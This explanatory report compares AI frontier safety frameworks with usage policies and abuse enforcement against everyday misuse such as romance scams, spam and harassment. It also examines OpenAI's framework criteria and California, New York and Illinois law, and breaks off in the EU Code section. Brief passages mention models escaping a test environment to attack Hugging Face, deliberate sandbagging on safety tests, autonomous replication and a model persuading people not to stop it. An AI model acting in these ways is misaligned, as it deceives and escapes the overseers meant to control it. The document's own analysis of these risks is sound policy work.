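# Who handles everyday AI misuse: frontier safety frameworks, usage policies and abuse teams

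## Two systems for preventing AI misuse

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), try to prevent misuse of those models in two separate ways. For the most serious dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties the release or development of their most capable models to tests for severe risks. For everyday harms such as fraud and harassment, they rely on a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, and an abuse team, the trust-and-safety staff and software that look for violations and act on them. Regulators and police deal with misuse that the company doesn't stop.

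OpenAI described this split in almost the same words in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The document covers the company's work on "frontier risk" first and its measures against "non-frontier risks" separately.

This division of labour raises two questions. The first is whether usage rules, account bans and prosecutions contain the harms that the frameworks leave out. The second is whether anyone measures, before a model is released, how much more useful it has become for everyday misuse.

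### High-volume misuse

Most everyday misuse is high-volume misuse, in which each act does limited harm but people repeat it very often. In a romance scam, for example, a scammer poses as a possible partner, wins the target's trust and then asks for more and more money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, "mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. The scammers' own messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and were taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI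 could not verify either figure.

Harassment campaigns target a person's safety or reputation. OpenAI also banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had been using ChatGPT to edit status reports on a long effort to silence dissidents. According to the reports, at least hundreds of staff with thousands of fake accounts posted in bulk, forged documents and filed bogus complaints against the dissidents' social media accounts. Thousands of such complaints can drive someone offline.

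Bulk spam takes less skill than either, because the sender just sends thousands of unwanted messages and hopes that a few people answer. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group that had ChatGPT write cold-call text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's.

None of these schemes needs AI. The scam operations that OpenAI banned in 2025 mostly added its models to their existing methods, using the models to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. This made them more efficient and let them operate at a larger scale, which matters a good deal because their business depends on volume.

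### How a frontier safety framework works

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped devise the idea. The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular attacker could use an AI model to cause a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the industry's own safety body, describes how analysts either start with a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask what help the attacker would have needed, or start with a model's abilities and ask what someone could do with them. A finished threat model specifies the attacker, the task and the skill the attacker lacks.

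From this the developer derives a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. For instance, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021.

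Testing comes next, typically before release and often during training and after release too. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, because a model that underperforms in the test could score below the threshold when its real ability is above it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to protect its parameters against theft and make the dangerous ability harder for users to reach. Otherwise, the framework requires nothing more for that danger.

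Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a release gate, a test or review that can delay or stop the release. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. At OpenAI, a board committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied about safety.

OpenAI's Astra model went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems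 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra, but the finding required it to put stronger safeguards in place. These include new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

So a framework can take up a developer's time and money, and developers apply it to a short list of dangers. METR's table of what each policy covers repeatedly lists weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but has no separate entry for fraud or spam. The closest category is harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice use for models that change people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways at scale. OpenAI once tracked persuasion under its framework but has since moved it out, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

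### How usage policies and abuse teams work

Everyday misuse falls under a different set of rules, the usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbids harassment and "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and offenders may lose access. It also forbids weapons development, so the gravest risks fall under both systems, while fraud mostly falls under usage policies alone.

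Developers build part of the policy into the model itself through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A model can refuse a request without preventing the misuse. The user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that he later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, and mentioned AI models that the operators ran on their own machines. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. The developer's abuse team can't monitor or ban people who do so.

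Classifiers, automated detectors that scan conversations for particular violations, back up the model's refusals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude and run during the conversation. When one flags possible spam, the system can give the model extra instructions to change its answer and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop the answer. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) without blocking too many innocent users or using too much computing power.

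Some abuse is visible only across many exchanges, so Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then examines the summaries for each account. It uses this method to watch for influence operations, among other things. Its investigators also compare accounts with normal patterns of use and follow the forums where offenders gather. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. If an offence is serious enough, they close the account, ban any other accounts the user has and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Bans are routine. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million in the first half of the year.

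Referral to the police is much rarer. OpenAI notifies them when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. When the police request user data, OpenAI (2026) provides it only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. These criteria suit violence far better than fraud, because someone losing their savings to a romance scam is seldom in that kind of danger.

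Enforcement can fail even in cases of violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one failure in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the killings at Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged the future perpetrator's account, and human reviewers had looked at it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The perpetrator also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. The company has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would refer the same account today.

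### One scam operator, two systems

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one operator in enough detail to show where each system could have affected it. The group worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city with a reputation for scam compounds. It ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police officers to demand fines. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate conversations with targets, invent investment experts and produce images of forged passports and legal notices.

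| Stage | Frontier safety framework | Usage policy and abuse team |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Can hold the model back from everyone, but only over a listed danger. Fluent flattery is not one. | Can train the model to refuse fraud and get detectors ready. |
| Opening an account | No role | Can block sign-ups that look fraudulent. |
| Writing to targets | Safeguards watch for the listed dangers only. | Classifiers can flag, steer or stop an answer. |
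| Running the network | No role | Investigators can connect the accounts, ban them and warn other companies. |
| After the ban | No role | Can look out for new accounts. Arrests and seizures are up to the police. |

The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI closed the accounts, shared technical indicators with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to keep the group from coming back. By then the operators may have dealt with hundreds of targets. If the scammers' own conversations are accurate, individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but nobody knows the total.

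The group's misuse was hard for classifiers to detect because much of it was translation, and an affectionate message looks much the same whether it comes from a scammer or a husband away from home. A forged passport is easier to spot. A ban removes a tool, but the group still has its staff, phones and list of victims. OpenAI has found that large scam centres very often respond to disruption by starting again with small changes.

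The two systems differ mainly in when they act and how many people they affect. A framework applies to the model before release and can keep everyone from using it. An abuse team acts against users, mostly after release and one network at a time, when some of the harm has already happened. A framework could keep a scammer from using a new model, but only incidentally, if the developer withheld the model because it was too good at hacking.

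Developers sometimes test for everyday misuse before release, and the results can change what they ship. Anthropic's tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that it could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launching the tool, the company built new detection methods and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. It did not mention any threshold at which the risk of spam would have stopped the launch.

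### Refusal tests and capability tests

How much such testing reveals depends on what the testers measure. Suppose they are studying investment scams and ask a model for a week of messages in which a fictitious gold trader persuades a widow to move her savings. In a refusal test, they word the request in many ways and count how often the model declines. In a capability test, they measure how well the messages work when the model complies. They get the messages by using a version without refusal training or by presenting the request as part of a novel, then perhaps count how many volunteers in a simulated exchange agree to pay. To measure uplift, they also need a comparison group who receive messages that a scammer wrote with older tools.

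The two results can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model complies with 10 of every 100 scam requests, and 2 of every 100 people who receive the resulting message fall for it. Its successor complies with only 5 requests, but 6 of every 100 recipients fall for its messages. The new model is twice as safe on a refusal test. Yet if scammers make 100 requests and send each message they obtain to 100 people, the old model produces 20 victims (10 × 2) and the new one 30 (5 × 6). A scammer who rewords the request until the model complies gains even more from the new model, getting three times as many victims per message as before.

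A developer can run both kinds of test on the same danger. OpenAI's original 2023 framework scored each risk before and after safety measures, separating what the model could do from what it would do for an ordinary user. Anthropic, in its general account of pre-release testing, uses the two kinds of test for different dangers. It checks whether Claude keeps to the usage policy on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation, and it reserves uplift tests for high-risk domains such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The results go into a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's finding about spam still concerned capability, though the company did not quantify how much more spam a person could send with the tool than without it.

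## What the companies' frameworks say and why

OpenAI says it limits its frontier safety framework to a few dangers so that the worst risks get the most attention. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI adds that its other safety measures cover many harms below that level. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework's purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it is not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

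The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. This helps explain why a company might want two systems, but not which one should handle a romance scam. AI developers have drawn the line in different places, and OpenAI bases its choice on more than the size of the harm.

### OpenAI's five criteria

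OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if the danger meets five criteria. The table lists the criteria alongside biological weapons, which OpenAI does track.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm. | A novice uses the model's help to make a known biological weapon. |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm. | OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. |
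| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in severe harm, as defined above. | An attack could kill thousands of people. |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and the kind of attacker. | A novice in 2021 would have lacked the expertise. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it. | Nobody can reverse the deaths. |

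Three kinds of ability currently meet all five: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" would create a new route with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

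OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for dangers that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It studies these and works on tests for them. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. Fraud is on neither list, and readers can only tell which criterion excludes it by applying the criteria themselves.

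### Applying the criteria to romance fraud

If a future model could run a romance scam from the first message to the last payment, one person with a few computers could do the work of a Cambodian scam compound.

The risk is **plausible** because the causal path is easy to describe. The fake dating service in Cambodia already used AI for much of the writing but still needed people to manage the victims. If a model did that work too, the number of victims would no longer depend on how many staff the operator could find and house.

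The **measurable** criterion is harder to meet, though probably not impossible. In a capability test, a volunteer's willingness to give up play money in an afternoon is only weak evidence of what a lonely person will do with real savings over three months. Biological tests have a similar weakness, since answering questions about laboratory problems is different from making a pathogen. OpenAI accepts such tests as approximations, and it rated the persuasiveness of its own models under the previous version of the framework.

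OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so many small losses could in principle add up to a severe harm. If each victim lost $5,000, it would take 40 million victims to reach $200 billion. If 2% of the people contacted paid, the scammer would have to contact 2 billion people. Romance fraud alone is therefore unlikely to meet the severity criterion. But OpenAI asks for a plausible threat model within a whole area of ability, and a model that could run romance scams could presumably also run investment scams and impersonate the police. Whether fraud is severe enough therefore depends partly on how broadly OpenAI defines the area.

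**Net new.** Romance fraud is much older than AI, but it could still meet this criterion, because an outcome also counts as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. One person doing the work of a scam compound would qualify on at least two of those grounds. Most of the scams that OpenAI's investigators have described so far would not qualify, because the operators used AI to do familiar work more efficiently.

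The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is the clearest obstacle. A romance scam takes weeks or months, and losses across a population would take even longer to build up. In the meantime, banks can hold payments, social media companies can remove profiles and AI developers can ban accounts. A victim may never get the money back, but these measures can still protect other people.

OpenAI probably means harm that leaves no time to react, which slow, repeated fraud does not fit. The wording leaves some doubt, because OpenAI asks whether people feel the severe harm immediately "once realized", and people would certainly have felt fraud by the time it had cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But on that reading, almost any large harm would meet the criterion.

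OpenAI is more willing to count slow, repeated harm when the crime is hacking. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and OpenAI includes growth in the *volume* of existing cyberattacks among the associated harms. Many of those attacks, like fraud, harm one victim at a time, and defenders can respond between them. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons likewise concerns more frequent attacks with known agents. So an increase in a familiar crime can count towards a threshold. OpenAI may treat hacking differently from fraud because a single cyberattack can do far more damage than any single romance scam, for example by shutting down a power station within hours.

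Deception does appear in the framework as a means to something else. One research category, long-range autonomy, covers models that could carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, tricking people if necessary. Another, autonomous replication, covers models that could survive, spread and acquire resources, and could commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". Here OpenAI explicitly counts the combined harm of many acts. Romance scams might fall under this category if a model ran them to pay for its own servers, but would not if a gang ran them and kept the money.

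### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework had a category much closer to fraud. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to what investment scammers try to do.

The category also affected whether OpenAI could release a model. Under the first version, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained high or continue training one whose risk remained critical. According to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release.

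The second version removed persuasion altogether. OpenAI gave three reasons:

- Persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for severe harm.
- Many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI cited its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.
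- Other measures already applied. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

These measures fit political manipulation better than fraud. A record of where a photograph came from might expose a fake profile picture, but it doesn't help with a translated love letter. Limits on lobbying don't affect romance scammers. Of the measures OpenAI named, the one that affects these scammers most directly is misuse investigations, which start after the model is in use.

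OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one technical explanation in the rules, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He has some sympathy for this requirement, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts may not belong in a framework for catastrophes. But he objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it. He thinks OpenAI sees persuasion risks as "mundane and reversible", and he doesn't expect them to stay that way.

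The objection is stronger for a model that can sway almost anyone than for a romance scam. A scam victim may ignore every warning, but the scammer hasn't been talking to the victim's bank, which can still refuse the transfer.

Other experts cited in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the change. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk was hard to assess before release and much less clearly defined than a chemical attack or a hack. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

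Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected to how OpenAI measured severity. She argued that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" or to people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's definition excludes this kind of harm unless it affects thousands of people or costs enormous sums. It would also exclude a romance scam that takes one widow's entire savings.

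Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, was more concerned about the timing. She thought it would be a troubling trend if companies lowered the priority of particular risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them. The medium ratings partly support her concern, but they don't show that OpenAI removed the category because its models were approaching the limit.

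The anonymous researcher's point about testing is a reasonable practical argument for having no threshold, but it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision. The company created its research categories partly for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously, and it could have put persuasion there, as it did with nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but the results no longer count towards a threshold that could delay a release.

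Opinions of the new version as a whole were also mixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible and the treatment of misaligned models much better than before, but judged the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate". Among other things, it complained that OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

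### Anthropic's definition of catastrophe

Anthropic puts no number on the harms its framework covers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes catastrophic risk as the worst harm that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

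In one sentence of its framework, Anthropic explains that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". Its reason for leaving those concerns out is similar to OpenAI's. It wants to keep the framework focused on its main measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

Fraud is harder to fit under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's framework. Under OpenAI's dollar figure, many losses could add up to a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's definition, fraud would presumably have to do something like undermine the banking system. The policy's thresholds cover very different capabilities, including helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, standing in for the rare experts who could design new ones, and automating the work of large research teams.

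Enforcing usage policies can also help protect against the severe risks that the frameworks cover. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against weapon-making by restricting what a model will do, quickly detecting and acting on usage policy violations, or both. OpenAI also accepts monitoring and enforcement as a safeguard against severe misuse. The same kind of detection can therefore support both the frameworks and the usage policies, but the companies ask for much more evidence that it works against weapons. Anthropic wants a strong case that attackers would struggle to get around the measures. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should perform and has a group of senior staff judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Neither framework requires a similar case for fraud.

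Even the commitments on catastrophic risk have limits. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0 of its framework took effect in February 2026, it has separated the steps it plans to take alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has a narrower exception. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

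Anthropic (2026) has logged many revisions to its safety framework since the first version in September 2023. They mostly concern the thresholds for weapons and automated research, the security of its models, and outside review of its risk reports. None added a threshold for fraud.

### Companies that have included scams or manipulation

Meta once counted scams as a possible catastrophe. Its *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* is dated 3 February 2025 in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policies. Meta defined catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity that could plausibly result directly from access to its models. 9to5Mac reported that the examples included "fully automated scams against individuals and businesses, causing widespread harm". Meta listed these scams under cybersecurity, alongside the ability to break into a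 well-protected corporate network without human help.

This matters for interpreting OpenAI's criteria, because OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired them. According to thezvi, Meta was also the first to propose that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. If so, Meta introduced the main obstacle to including fraud, although it had put automated scams on its own list of catastrophes. The requirement alone doesn't settle whether to include fraud, because a company still has to decide whether fraud on a very large scale would be reversible.

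In April 2026, Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as significantly updated and more rigorous. The new framework covers three areas: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Fraud has no area of its own, but it had none in 2025 either, so the headings don't show whether Meta still treats automated scams as a cybersecurity catastrophe. Ordinary harmful content is more clearly outside the framework, since Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which accompanied a model released in April 2026, discusses "broader content safety" separately from the catastrophic risks that the framework governs.

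Google has taken a different approach by setting a threshold for manipulation itself. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if three things are true:

- It can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it.
- It can do this in particular high-stakes situations that Google has identified.
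- The result could reasonably be additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Once a model reaches this threshold, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The responsible reviewers must accept it before general release. This requirement covers something close to fraud, though Google calls the threshold exploratory, describes the research behind it as "nascent" and warns that it may change the threshold substantially.

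Google also recognises that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself, which are much the same considerations that seem to keep persuasion out of OpenAI's framework. Google uses them to decide how strongly to protect the model's parameters from theft, and on these grounds it argues against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation. It still keeps manipulation in its framework and tests for it, so a company can take the slowness of a harm into account without dropping the harm.

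The threshold would still miss a good deal of romance fraud because Google, like OpenAI, focuses on severe harm, although Google gives no figure for it. Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe", which seem much better suited to scams. So far, Google has set these only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risk that a model escapes human control, but it may add others later.

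Google's threshold also concerns a model's power to change minds, but many scammers want something simpler. The group in Poipet used ChatGPT largely to translate. A new model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor could still help such a group by translating more languages at a lower price. That improvement would more easily meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which refers to cost and scale, but the fraud does not meet all of the other four criteria.

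Among the smaller developers in METR's comparison, Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks specific to the domain in which a customer uses the model. Such a framework could in principle cover fraud in a banking product even if the fraud isn't catastrophic. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. Romance scams are malicious use in the ordinary sense, but xAI concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

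### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The previous month, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to that incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the framework dated back to 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

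At the same time, the company said it was extending its monitoring across the development process, adding safeguards earlier, applying stricter ones to the later stages of training and using more computing power to study how its models reason and act. These changes have more to do with what the models might do on their own than with misuse by scammers.

The announcement came amid a dispute over who was doing the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said on 18 August, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.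 Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so they disagreed mainly about whether a separate team still existed. The answer makes little difference for everyday misuse, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework more than a year earlier.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026 it announced that Astra might already have reached that level and tightened its safeguards, but it had not published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

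OpenAI still used the old risk levels. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated the model Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI has, however, published parts of its new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to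 use by employees, and another before it could be released to the public. The reviews consider whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitoring and isolation from the internet would contain it if it didn't. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

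## What the law counts as catastrophic or systemic risk

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, no American law specified what such a framework had to cover. That September, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

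The American laws exclude everyday misuse about as firmly as the companies do, and in one respect more firmly. The European code can cover fraud and harassment, but it largely leaves developers to decide whether either counts as a systemic risk.

### California's definition

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must deal with "catastrophic risk". In the text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

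- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- It arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a serious offence "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The offences are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

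The definition covers some fraud, because theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by deception. Property can be intangible, so money in a bank account presumably counts. California's financial threshold of $1 billion is also far lower than OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars". If each victim of a romance scam lost $5,000, the losses would pass $1 billion with just over 200,000 victims. However, the law's other two conditions exclude most fraud.

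Harassment is not on the list of offences, so a harassment campaign could normally count only if it involved extortion or assault and either injured dozens of people or cost $1 billion in a single incident.

### One attack and a million frauds

Suppose a model breaks into a payment company without human direction and causes $1.1 billion in damage, while a gang uses the same model to cheat a million people out of $1,100 each. The total loss is the same, but only the break-in meets California's definition of catastrophic risk. The table compares these two cases with three variations.

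| What happens | Single incident? | No meaningful human oversight? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a payment company by itself and causes $1.1 billion in damage. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hackers direct a model in the same attack. | Yes | No | No |
| A gang directs a model that defrauds a million people of $1,100 each. | Probably not | No | No |
| A model defrauds the same million people by itself. | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
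| A model, by itself, tricks one bank into transferring $1.1 billion. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gang's frauds fail two of the conditions, because each theft has its own victim and payment, and people direct the model throughout. The oversight condition also excludes much hacking. On a plain reading, SB 53 covers a model's help to human wrongdoers only when it involves weapons. OpenAI's framework is broader here, because its cybersecurity thresholds also cover models that help human hackers.

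The hardest case is a model that commits a million frauds by itself, because SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". A regulator could argue that one model carrying out one operation is one incident. The developer could reply that each theft is a separate incident because each has a different victim.

The bill's history favours the developer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A long-running fraud is a scheme in the ordinary sense. By the time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed late amendments, the definition mentioned only a single incident. Legislators had also lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, so they weren't simply narrowing the bill, and they may not have been thinking about fraud. But the deletion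 makes it harder to argue that a million thefts count as a single incident.

This leaves developers with few duties under SB 53 for everyday misuse. When they release a new model, they must publish any general restrictions on its use, which in practice means much of the usage policy. They don't have to report whether the model has become better at what the policy forbids. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a scam network like those OpenAI has been banning would not count as one.

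### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also ties harm to a single event. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the act's original text, and its new definition matches California's almost word for word, including the phrase "theft by false pretense". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), gives the same single-incident condition.

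New York sets a stricter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The office in charge of New York's law is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, a regulator with good reason to be interested in fraud, but the act does not require the office to collect reports of ordinary scams.

Illinois' law, SB 315, has the same condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses the phrase "theft by false pretense", with the same requirements that the harm come from one incident and that the model act without meaningful oversight. The firm's summary lists "fraud" among the offences, which could make the Illinois law seem broader than the others.

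The three states did not reach their agreement independently, which weakens it as evidence for the companies' division. California's legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice", and that the state needed to make their reporting more consistent. New York's bill repeats the point. Illinois modelled its bill on the other two. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to create a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

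The definition may also be hard to change in California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the act in annual reports starting in 2028.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risk" and, according to the European Commission, is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

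The chapter names four risks that all of these developers must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for newcomers to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
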